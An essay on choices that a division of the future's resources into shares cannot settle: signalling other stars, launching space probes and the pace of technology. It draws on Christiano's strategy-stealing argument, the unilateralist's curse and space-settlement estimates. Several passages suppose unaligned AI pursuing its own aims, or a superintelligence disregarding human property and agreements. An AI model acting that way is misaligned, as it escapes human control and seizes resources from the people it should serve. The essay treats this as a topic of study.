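# Decisions that dividing the future's resources cannot settle: space expansion, other civilizations and the pace of technology

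## The idea of dividing the future into shares

Space holds far more matter and energy than people have ever used, and some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think AI could bring a large part of it within human reach. Several of them picture a good outcome as a division in which each person, group, company or state receives a *share*, a part of the future's resources that it controls and may use as it likes, together with an AI system capable enough to manage it. People who disagree about religion or the point of life would then have little to settle, because they could build different societies on different planets.

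Dividing the future into shares cannot settle some decisions. If one group broadcasts to a nearby star, it announces all of humanity to any inhabitants, even if other groups wanted to stay silent. How people could make such decisions together is a separate problem from who owns what. The reasons for expecting shares at all come from an argument about competition.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers how people would fare in competition with unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue their own aims rather than their users'. It starts from an argument by Jessica Taylor, who, like Christiano, is an AI alignment researcher. If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, the people who control the other 99% can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the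 AI does, all hundred competitors are in the same position, and each should expect to end up with about 1% of the influence over the future. People as a whole should therefore expect to keep about 99%.

The argument depends on Christiano's assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win it a similar amount of influence. Unaided people plainly couldn't do this against a much more intelligent opponent, but people with equally capable AI on their side might, since their AI could find the same strategy and carry it out for them.

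The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetric games where an extra move can never hurt, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then play that same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. Competition over the future resembles such a game only loosely.

The human group copies only the way an AI gathers resources and power. An AI that wants to fill the universe with some particular object can begin at once, whereas people mostly have not worked out what they want from the far future. Christiano therefore writes about *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power whose holder can decide later what to use them for. In the comments on his essay, he contrasted two instructions that a user might give an AI. One is to start a car company because car companies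 are profitable. The other is to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits, which leaves the AI free to use any method a rival would use.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a persistent critic in that discussion, doubted that this works. He argued that an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes, including a failure to understand a subtle strategy well enough to adopt it. Christiano answered that users don't need to know which resources matter, as long as they want their AI to accumulate useful ones and the AI can judge usefulness as well as a rival can. But he shared some of Dai's worry, because people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI when it seems like a good idea, and people who care little about the long run will have less influence over it.

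Wei Dai also noticed that people, himself included, were using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two separate claims. The narrow claim is that a group keeps its share of influence. The broad claim is that keeping this share also leads to an acceptable outcome, which depends on what the universe is like and on what people value. The difference matters for decisions with one outcome for everybody. A group with 60% of all influence can shape roughly 60% of the planets as it likes, but we can't infer from the narrow claim how much that 60% is worth on a question with only two answers.

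### Galaxies as property

If influence over the future stays roughly proportional to present holdings, company stock bought today begins to look like a claim on stars. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel come close to this conclusion using growth theory. They argue that the accumulation of wealth now partly corrects itself. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate equipment, its return falls and wages rise. Once AI and robots can replace all labor, machines stay useful however many there are, and the correction stops. Without strong redistribution, they argue, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition or to their heirs, and within that group to those who save most and invest for the longest term. Recommending the essay to his readers, Patel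 wrote of the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

Shares would stay fixed only in a special case. Trammell and Patel think inequality would level off only if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Even then, they suggest, the Gini coefficient for income (0 when all incomes are equal, 1 when one person receives everything) might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They expect returns to differ, because some of the fastest-growing investments are in private firms open only to large investors. This doesn't contradict Christiano, whose assumption compares groups of similar size. A small saver cannot invest like a sovereign wealth fund, but a great many small savers might be able to if they pooled their money.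 Trammell and Patel accept that AI might make pooling easier but doubt that the gap in returns would vanish.

Other writers would hand out shares on purpose. The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, offers its scenario *AI 2040* (2026) as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. In the epilogue, everyone receives a tradable ticket to a tiny part of the reachable universe, which a commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A* put at about one ten-billionth. The reachable universe contains very roughly 20 billion times the ordinary matter of the Milky Way, so an equal share for each of 8 billion people would contain about as much ordinary matter as two and a half Milky Ways. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team kept the auctions for galaxies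 out of the main text because it feared that policymakers in Washington would find them too strange.

People already dispute how large the shares should be and whether owners may sell them. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026) objects that the rich would buy up the shares, much as a few buyers gained control of Russian state companies after the government gave ordinary citizens shares in them. It argues that the poor would lose more than luxuries, because usable energy ultimately limits how many years a mind can run. The proposed remedies, shares that nobody can sell or a gradual allocation in shells 1,000 light-years deep, would still divide the future's resources.

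In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen (2026) rejects the idea of dividing the future into shares. He argues that property rights are entries in government databases that hold only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A chief executive with an AI loyal to him alone would hardly step down because the board had a legal right to remove him. A superintelligence with its own aims would have no better reason to honor a stock certificate, and if many such systems agreed to respect one another's property, humans would not be parties to the agreement. Lermen adds that even an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

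Alexander replied in the comments, defending galaxy ownership as one possible scenario among many. He agreed that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. But companies now train their models to follow a written specification, and he sees a strong possibility that superintelligence will follow one too, with instructions such as serving users well and not breaking the law. Government and markets could then develop from today's, partly because nobody would have time to overturn them. Another commenter worried that a company as a whole, rather than a lone conspirator at the top, might align its AI to itself and shut out the rest of the world. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other assumptions behind the ownership scenario, including that humans can still invest sensibly when AI outthinks them and that everybody respects private property indefinitely and at unlimited scale.

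There is no precedent for this, so both sides argue by analogy. Lermen's cases show that a legal title alone won't restrain someone much stronger, but not who the stronger party will be. If it is a single company, or an AI that serves nobody, there will be practically no shares and no joint decisions. If power stays with many parties, each with AI it can trust, shares become possible, but the parties would have to agree on the division and enforce it.

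### What capable AI supplies and what it leaves open

Suppose things go that well. An *AI-empowered party* is a person, group, company or state with a claim to a share, whose AI advisers and agents are capable and serve it faithfully. Such a party gets competent advice. In Plan A as Alexander describes it, for example, voters and politicians use AI forecasters to see where a policy would lead before they choose it. The party's agents also carry out its instructions without pursuing interests of their own. Negotiation becomes easier too. Alexander imagines AI systems with different values resolving their conflicts through economic bargaining too complicated for people to follow.

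Two parties can accept the same forecast and still want different things, and AI that faithfully serves each of them may even harden the difference. In the Alignment Forum discussion, one commenter expected religious believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and expected the practice to spread as people imitated one another and competed to look loyal. Another objected to giving fundamentalists large parts of the universe. Someone replied that people once fought wars over religion all the time, and that tolerating one another has worked better than most other arrangements they have tried.

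That reply is a good argument for dividing resources, since people can do so without changing their minds about what is worthwhile. But division works only if people respect the borders and little of importance crosses them, and borders need common rules. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, explains why such rules would be hard to enforce. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbors might need millions of years to find out and respond, so punishment after the fact would be useless. Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard to enforce a short universal code that includes respect for property. It acknowledges that it hasn't settled how people would decide what the code prohibits. So even a scheme to protect separate property requires the owners to make a decision together first.

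### A signal to a nearby star

Suppose two parties agree to a *partition*, which divides all resources into shares and lets each party decide only about its own. One party gets 60% and the other gets 40%. The larger party covers its planets with cities, the smaller one keeps its planets wild, and neither needs the other's permission. Then astronomers find a nearby star that may have inhabitants. The larger party wants to send a signal and the smaller party does not.

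Moving the border between the two parties won't settle whether to signal other civilizations, because a signal from any planet reveals the location of the whole neighborhood. This is an *indivisible choice*, one with a single outcome for all parties, so no partition lets each have its own (borderline cases call for a stricter test). Better advice may not settle it either. Suppose both parties' advisers put the chance of a hostile listener at one in a thousand. The parties could still disagree about whether to signal, because the larger one thinks a conversation with another civilization is worth that risk and the smaller one thinks no benefit could justify it.

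The parties need a *decision procedure*, a rule that turns their views into one binding outcome. They could vote, or they could bargain, with one side perhaps compensating the other for giving way. The way votes are counted can change the outcome even if nobody's opinion changes. If votes count in proportion to resources, the vote is 60 to 40 for sending the signal. If each party has one vote, they tie. If each person has one vote, the smaller party contains most of the people, and everyone votes with their party, the signal isn't sent.

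When a vote ties or a negotiation fails, the outcome depends on the *default*, which is what happens, or what each party may do, if they reach no agreement. If the default lets either party transmit alone, the party in favor sends the signal, whether it holds 1% of resources or 60%. If the default requires everyone's consent, no one sends a signal, regardless of how much each party holds. The two parties therefore have reason to argue about the default before they discuss the star.

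The larger party might also ignore the procedure and transmit anyway. A vote by resources might have produced the same outcome, but the smaller party would have much less reason to accept it without one. A decision is *legitimate* when the way the parties made it gives those who lose by it good reason to accept it. A vote by resources may not meet that standard. If the larger party has its 60% share because of who owned technology stocks in the decade when AI arrived, the smaller party could accept the border for the sake of peace and still deny that wealth should decide whether to reveal everyone's location.

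Three large choices appear to have this structure. The first is whether anyone should launch probes to settle space, when, and under what rules, since the earliest launches could determine what is left for everybody else. The second is whether to signal other civilizations, stay silent or answer a call, and in each case one party's act can expose all the others. The third is how fast new technological capabilities should arrive. In Plan A, the United States and China raise a common ceiling on AI at the same rate and at the same time, because each fears what the other would do if it slowed down alone.

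## What makes a choice indivisible

A choice is indivisible if it has one outcome for all parties, which means they have to make it together rather than separately. How much can go wrong if they have no decision procedure depends on who can bring about that outcome alone and whether anyone can undo it afterwards.

The Earth's climate is a useful example. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that each of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost one degree. The nineteen can't keep a warmer climate for themselves, so the choice has one outcome for all, and any one of twenty governments can bring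 it about. It can be partly undone, since the particles will settle once the nation stops releasing them, but a harvest that failed in the meantime won't come back. A country's choice of official language, by contrast, doesn't have one outcome for all, because its neighbors go on speaking as before.

### One party can signal, but silence takes everyone

Economists have studied the second question in connection with public goods, such as flood defenses, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways separate efforts combine into one result. In the ordinary case, they add up. In a *weakest-link* case, the result equals the smallest effort, as a chain holds only as much as its weakest link. In a *best-shot* case, it equals the largest effort, as when many laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough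 for everyone.

Shares matter most where efforts add up. A party that owns 60% of the factories can prevent most of the pollution by cleaning up its own. In a best-shot case, size stops mattering once a party is able to act at all. Sending a signal to another star works this way, since whether anyone notices depends mainly on the strongest transmission. Staying silent is a weakest-link case, because all the parties together are only as quiet as the loudest of them. Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, a group can keep its share of influence, but that gives little protection here, since even a group with 99% of all resources can silence only its own planets.

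Few real cases are this pure. In a correction to his article, Hirshleifer (1985) described intermediate cases in which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still count. Silence may be one of these, because a second transmission gives distant listeners another chance to notice and so does further damage, though probably less than the first.

Hirshleifer predicted that volunteers would undersupply a public good by less than in the ordinary case when the smallest contribution determines the result (the weakest-link case), because anyone who slacks also lowers the result for himself. He predicted a larger shortfall than in the ordinary case when only the largest contribution counts (the best-shot case), because everyone can hope that somebody else will make the effort. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models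 of Public Goods*, strongly supported both predictions. Hirshleifer also thought the weakest-link structure explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behavior, since survival may then depend on each person doing his duty.

This would be fairly good news if everybody wanted silence, but a party that wants to transmit loses nothing it values by breaking it. Those who object cannot cancel the signal without using force. So when an act is contested, the best-shot structure leads to too much of it, whereas Hirshleifer worried about too little.

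### The unilateralist's curse

An act that any one of many parties can take alone tends to happen too often, even if none of them is selfish or reckless. Bostrom and his co-authors called this tendency the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, measured by its contribution to the common good, so that it does harm. No party knows this. Each one's estimate is the true value plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each party acts if its estimate is positive. It therefore acts only if its error is greater than 1, and the probability of that is about 16%. The probability that a given party holds back is 84%, so the probability that at least one of *N* parties acts is

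1 − 0.84^*N*.

The chance that at least one party acts is 58% with five parties and 97% with twenty. If the twenty averaged their estimates, they would almost always see that the act is harmful, since the average would be positive only about four times in a million. But the most optimistic party's estimate decides whether the act happens. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value wins and pays for it.

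Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide a touch of home, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse is milder when people can reverse an act, but it remains because undoing mistakes takes resources, some damage occurs before anyone notices, and parties who disagree may keep reversing one another's actions.

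A rule requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, in which beneficial acts are blocked. If an act has a true value of +1 and any of twenty parties can veto it, the arithmetic is the same with the signs reversed, so somebody blocks the act 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may come from differing estimates of the common good, though others plainly reflect national interest.

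The third question helps determine which error is worse. A party that wrongly vetoes a signal to a nearby star can allow it next century, but nobody can recall a signal once it is sent, so a rule that errs toward silence looks sensible for that choice. The case for a veto is weaker when waiting also causes losses, as it does for space settlement, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

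Another objection is that people who acted without permission have often turned out to be right. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support their remedy, which is for parties to hold back until the bias toward acting disappears. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most officials with the same access would presumably have opposed it. They answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

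Neither reply shows that acting alone has done more harm than good. But the historical record, including successes such as newspaper leaks, comes from acts that humanity survived and could usually correct, so it is weak evidence about the choices at issue here, which leave no chance of correction.

### What better advice changes

Capable AI advisers should make the errors smaller. If they halve the standard deviation of the errors, a single party takes the harmful act 2% of the time, at least one of five parties does so 11% of the time, and at least one of twenty does so 37% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the same technology may also put the act within reach of more parties, and with about thirty of them the probability is back to one half.

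A party can also evaluate its estimate on the assumption that everyone else is less optimistic, since only then does its own decision make the difference. It will then require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two parties should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four parties only if it exceeds 1. They doubt that people could make this adjustment in practice, but an AI adviser might manage it if it knew roughly how many other parties there were and how reliable their estimates were.

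All of this assumes independent errors. If all twenty parties consult the same AI model, or similarly trained models, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where they share a single error, the probability of the harmful act falls from 97% to 16%, because twenty parties with one opinion are no more likely to act than one. But they also lose the benefit of checking with each other. A majority of five parties would approve the act only about 3% of the time if their errors were independent and of the same size as before, but 16% of the time if they shared a single error, because their vote would always be unanimous.

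Better advice also doesn't make people want the same things. In the model, the act has one true value for everybody. Suppose instead that it is worth −1 by the values of nineteen parties and +1 by the values of the twentieth, and that perfect advisers tell each party this. The twentieth party will certainly act. With its old, unreliable estimates, it would have held back 16% of the time, so accurate advice has made things worse for the other nineteen. Strictly speaking, this is no longer the unilateralist's curse, because the party that decides for all is acting on different values and has not made a mistake.

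### Caring about what happens in other shares

In the cases so far, an act in one share affected the others. A choice can also concern everyone without such effects, because people care about what happens in shares other than their own.

Suppose one region belongs to builders, who like cities, and another to conservationists, who like wilderness. Each group wants its own region to be the way it likes, but cares even more about the other group's region. The builders want cities to replace the conservationists' wilderness because they believe the wild animals there suffer terribly. The conservationists want the builders' planets left wild for the sake of the rare species there. The two groups then rank the four possible outcomes as follows.

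| Rank | Builders | Conservationists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cities in both regions | Wilderness in both regions |
| 2 | Swap: builders keep theirs wild, conservationists build | Swap: builders keep theirs wild, conservationists build |
| 3 | Each region does what it likes at home | Each region does what it likes at home |
| 4 | Wilderness in both regions | Cities in both regions |

If each region decides about its own planets, the builders build and the conservationists don't. Both groups would have preferred the swap. Ranking the outcomes from the point of view of both groups together doesn't help, because the ranking goes in a circle:

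1. The conservationists have the final say over their own planets, so "each does what it likes" ranks above "cities in both regions".
2. The builders have the final say over theirs, so "cities in both regions" ranks above the swap.
3. Everyone prefers the swap to "each does what it likes", so the swap ranks above that.

This is an instance of the economist Amartya Sen's liberal paradox. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen wanted to protect choices in which a nosy majority should have no say, such as whether to have pink walls or sleep on one's belly. He proved that no rule can meet two modest conditions for every possible set of preferences: giving at least two people the final say over one private matter each, and ranking one outcome above another whenever everybody prefers it.

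The paradox arises only when people care about each other's private matters. If the builders and the conservationists cared only about their own planets, a partition would suit both. Because they also care about each other's planets, they might sign a contract to swap, using the partition as a starting point for bargaining. But a neighbor can also exploit this concern by making threats. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes how someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who cares. Whether the victim gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if the person threatening him had never existed.

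The concern is hardest to dismiss when the neighbor is a dictatorship. If somebody could enforce a division of the universe between the United States and China, it might let an autocrat do as he liked with a large part of space and everyone ever born there. Past dictators have had to fear foreign enemies, uprisings and their own deaths. A partition that secured the borders would remove the first danger, which could help the dictatorship last, and loyal AI could remove much of the second. If the ruler could also extend his life or entrust his policies to AI, the result might be *lock-in*, a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change.

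Defenders of partition can reasonably reply that if strong disapproval justified interference, no share would be safe, since dictators disapprove of democracies too. Forethought itself warns that a majority could ban things it doesn't much value but minorities value highly. A more limited rule would let people live as they choose and guarantee everyone the right to leave. That would help subjects who know they are badly treated, but not digital minds designed never to complain about servitude, a possibility Forethought also raises. Someone would have to decide what protection such minds get, and the decision would bind every share.

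### Where dividing works

Partition may still be the best available way to settle many disagreements. In Forethought's example, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The first group could turn the Milky Way into a utopia by its own standards and leave all the other accessible galaxies to the second. Each group would get a future very close to the best it could imagine.

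The arrangement works because the groups want different things. One galaxy gives the first group nearly everything it wants, while the second group cares about how much it gets and not where. Forethought lists other differences that make exchange worthwhile. One group may want rocky planets to live on, while another may want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some people are impatient and others will wait. Some will accept a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Groups can even share resources, for instance by building a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

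Two groups have less to gain from a deal when both always want more of everything and want to use it in incompatible ways. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods. Either of them could probably strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can still each keep a share and leave the other alone. Neither can have as much as they would like, but that is a dispute about the size of shares, not an indivisible choice.

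The Milky Way bargain assumes that the first group is content not to interfere in the other galaxies, even if the utilitarians fill them with something it finds repellent. It also assumes that someone has already decided that people may settle those galaxies and when they may start.

### Are most side effects local?

*Liberalism Forever*, by Goldstein and Salib, defends markets and democracy as the way to govern even a civilization spread across space. It considers the worry that side effects will grow with the population until they overwhelm ordinary market exchange. Goldstein and Salib reply that this would require local acts to affect everyone everywhere, which they almost never do. A driver who risks a crash, for example, endangers the people nearby. The effects most likely to reach everyone are good ones, such as scientific discoveries, which everybody can use without using them up.

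This seems right as a description of ordinary economic life, and it rules out a lot. Most of what people build, buy and believe on one planet will hardly affect anyone a thousand light-years away. But the argument concerns what usually happens, and a few important, permanent exceptions are enough to cause serious trouble. The example of science also supports the argument only in part, because anyone can use dangerous knowledge without using it up, too. Bostrom and colleagues recount how the staff of the *Progressive* magazine worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, when probably only four governments had known it.

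Goldstein and Salib also expect AI to make contracts much cheaper to negotiate and enforce, so that side effects would matter less because the people affected could bargain with those responsible. They rely on the Coase theorem, an economic result according to which parties who can bargain at no cost reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal rights. Perhaps those who fear a signal could pay the others not to send it. Bargaining might be a good way to make such a choice, but the choice would remain indivisible because the agreement would still produce one outcome for everybody. Who pays whom would also still depend on the default.

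### Regions that lose touch

A different objection comes from cosmology. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so galaxies that gravity doesn't bind together will eventually be unable to exchange even light. The Milky Way will stay together with Andromeda and their smaller companions, but nearly everything else will lose contact with them over roughly 100 billion years. The regions will then be completely divided, because nothing that happens in one can affect another.

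For settlers in widely separated galaxies, this separation does make many choices local. It comes far too late for the choices that people face first, since everyone who might launch a probe or send a signal currently lives on one planet. It also doesn't help neighbors within the same group of galaxies, who never separate. It makes matters worse for anyone worried about dictatorship, because nobody will be able to reach the inhabitants of a distant tyranny, though people may still care about them.

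### How the three choices fare

Signaling to other civilizations comes closest to being completely indivisible, at least while all the parties live around one star or a few neighboring ones. The locality objection becomes stronger only as people spread out, because a hostile civilization that hears from one remote colony may never find the others. Silence is easier to reverse than signaling, since parties who stay silent can still signal later.

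Expansion into space is only partly indivisible. Once there are rules, different parties can settle different stars and do different things there, and the Milky Way bargain shows how much disagreement this could accommodate. But the decision to begin and the rules still have to be shared by everyone. The first launch has a best-shot structure, since one capable party can start the race for everybody, and a ban holds only if every capable party keeps it. How final the first launch is depends on whether anyone could stop or overtake the early probes.

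Of the three decisions, the pace of technology most mixes divisible and indivisible choices. A community can refuse new inventions inside its own share, as some religious communities do today, so adopting a technology is often a divisible choice. But the community can't choose how powerful its neighbors become, or prevent discoveries made elsewhere from changing what it has to defend itself against. The most advanced party determines what level of technology everyone else has to defend against, which is another best-shot case, and a common limit again requires the cooperation of every party that could exceed it. Slowing down is reversible in the sense that research can resume later, but there is no comparable way to take back a discovery once it has spread.

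## Whether, when and how to expand into space

Any party with the resources to launch probes could start settling space alone, so it matters how much a launch would require. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated this in *Eternity in six hours*. To explore why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, they first asked what humanity would need to reach other galaxies.

### What a launch would take

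Armstrong and Sandberg's plan depends on probes that copy themselves. A probe lands on an asteroid or planet in another galaxy, builds solar collectors and factories out of local material, and sends copies to other stars in that galaxy. The people who launch it need to build only the first machines. An acorn weighing one gram is a solar-powered device that builds a large structure and makes more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a 30-gram device with an AI and manipulator arms could do the job. They use 500 tons as a cautious upper limit for its mass, based on a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

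The energy would come from a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Robots would build it by taking Mercury apart. They would start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface, use the power to launch material into orbit, turn that material into more collectors, and use the extra power to mine faster. Because this growth is exponential, taking Mercury apart would take about 31 years, and most of the material would be removed in the last four.

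Electromagnetic launchers then accelerate the probes, each carrying only the rocket it needs to slow down at its destination. The table compares three kinds of rocket. Its last row assumes that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that the launchers waste half of that.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
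| Mass of one probe at launch | 35 tons | 15 tons | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within range | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time the whole swarm needs to power all launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

The fastest probes need so many spares because, at 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. If the devices weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the swarm would need between about 900 and 11,400 years for the same launches.

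Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, so these numbers describe what physics seems to allow and are not a forecast. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. But the estimate can tolerate large errors elsewhere, since even 11,400 years is negligible on this scale.

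### Why one launch could decide for everyone

By these figures, a party that controlled one-millionth of the swarm's output could launch a fission probe about every eight seconds. In 56 years it would have enough energy to send two probes to each of the 116 million galaxies within range, even if the owners of the rest of the output all opposed it.

Arguments that an advanced civilization would stay at home usually assume that everyone in it wants the same thing, as Armstrong and Sandberg point out. They name groups that would already expand into space if they could, including total utilitarians, space enthusiasts and some religious groups. Others might simply want to escape from oppressors or the police, and a few fast probes would be enough for that. A majority that wanted to stop them would do best to reach other galaxies first and station "police probes" across most of the reachable universe,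 even if it had no use for those galaxies and would prefer to leave them alone.

Later probes could overtake the early ones. A fission probe would need about 5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. A probe traveling at 99% of light speed would need about half as long, which gives a rival nearly 2.5 million years to build one and still arrive first. If the early probes already travel at 99% of light speed, the rival has at most 25,000 years and must travel at almost exactly the speed of light. Either way there is plenty of time to respond, but because the early probes can't be recalled, even people who think nobody should go can respond only by launching their own.

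### What waiting costs

If waiting meant losing a great deal, that would be a reason to let whoever is ready go ahead. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by waiting. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, every second of delay forgoes more than 10 trillion lives. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated minds, the figure is about 10^29 lives per second.

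Bostrom argues that whether people settle space at all matters far more than how soon they start, because galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now will probably change the starting date by only years or decades. He estimates that, from a utilitarian point of view, lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

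*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates how many galaxies become unreachable if we delay. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, a higher count than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because theirs included only bright galaxies. The limit moves inward by about one light-year per year, and an average of three galaxies pass out of reach each year.

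Three galaxies contain an enormous number of stars, but they are only about one part in 5 billion of what is available. A delay of a million years would put 0.02% of the total out of reach, 50 million years would put 1% out of reach, and a billion years about 20%. These proportions hardly depend on how fast the probes travel, but they assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that his limits might not apply if that model is wrong.

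The speed of the probes matters much more than the starting date, because the volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed. Probes that average 51% of light speed instead of 50% can reach 6% more galaxies, which would make up for roughly 300 million years of waiting.

Now take a delay of 1,000 years. It costs one part in 5 million. Suppose that people use the time to think, and as a result they use everything that remains 1% better. Compared with leaving at once, the future is then worth

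(1 − 0.0000002) × 1.01 = 1.0099998.

The gain from the improvement is about 50,000 times the loss from waiting, so waiting would be worthwhile even if it had only a one in 50,000 chance of bringing the improvement.

This assumes that nothing goes wrong on Earth during the wait. The gain disappears if waiting the full 1,000 years adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that ends expansion for good, which is an extra risk of only about one in 100,000 per year. The dangers on Earth are therefore a much better argument for leaving early than the galaxies moving out of reach.

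### Whose values the sum leaves out

On a *person-affecting* view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so the loss of possible future people is no reason to act. According to Bostrom, distant galaxies hardly matter to someone with this view if nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling them. That person would still see extinction as terrible, because it would take perhaps 40 years from each living person, but as comparable in scale to poverty and disease.

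If there is even a 1% chance that new medicine will let some people alive today live long enough to benefit from space expansion, they could have an enormous amount at stake. They would then want expansion to be fast as well as safe, because they would gain nothing if it began after they died. They would lose less from a delay if it held back only the launches and let medicine advance.

People who discount the future also get a different answer. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for about one part in 21,000 of its value, and a 1% improvement justifies waiting only one year. It justifies waiting 1,000 years only if the rate is about 0.001% a year or lower. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting for moral goods, but many of the parties will not be utilitarians.

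The calculation also assumes that twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much. Someone content with one galaxy would lose little if delay put others out of reach, and would also gain little from improving those still reachable. Someone who wants space left wild would see the loss of access to some galaxies as a benefit of delay.

### When the fastest settlers win

The parties may not remain free to choose how they expand. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that competition could decide it for them. He pictures settlement as a wave in which ships reach a star and found a colony, which later sends ships to stars farther out. If nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars, only the settlers with the highest sustainable average speed stay at the front, because the others find the next star already taken.

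A made-up example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose stars are 10 light-years apart and ships travel at a tenth of light speed, so each trip takes 100 years. Patient settlers spend 1,000 years building a good society before they send out new ships, while hasty ones spend 100. After 100,000 years, the hasty settlers have advanced 5,000 light-years and the patient ones about 900. If the stars are evenly spread in all directions, the patient settlers hold at most 0.6% of the territory, even if 99 of the first 100 ships were patient.

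The hasty settlers also have a reason to use as much of each star system as they can for the next launch, which is the "burning" in Hanson's title. In another essay, *The Great Filter*, Hanson describes colonists sending faster and riskier probes on longer and longer journeys for a chance to be first. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument suggests that a patient party could keep up by copying them. It would then keep its share of the stars, but going faster would use up much of the resources it had wanted that share for.

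Armstrong and Sandberg reply that selection needs many generations to work. Their probes fly straight to the target galaxy, so in the extreme case at most two steps separate the original culture from its last colony, and values have little chance to drift. *Space races*, a later paper that builds on their model, is more cautious. Direct launches use few resources and involve few generations, but the original plan wasn't designed for maximum speed, and competition within a civilization might still push it toward other strategies.

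Coordination between the parties may matter more than the length of the journeys. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. His 1998 result assumes that nobody can enforce claims to empty stars. If the parties agreed on those claims before anyone left, and could enforce them, arriving first would bring no reward. With direct launches, they might have only a few decades to do this, because the most important probes could all leave at about the same time.

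### The case for staying home, or for going later

Some writers think expansion is too dangerous to attempt, at least for now. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that it would make a catastrophe more likely. People who can steer asteroids away from Earth can also steer them toward it, and settlements on other worlds would become rival powers with no government above them. He sees the long-range nuclear missile, which travels through space, as a warning about where space technology leads. He would prefer a space program devoted to protecting the Earth.

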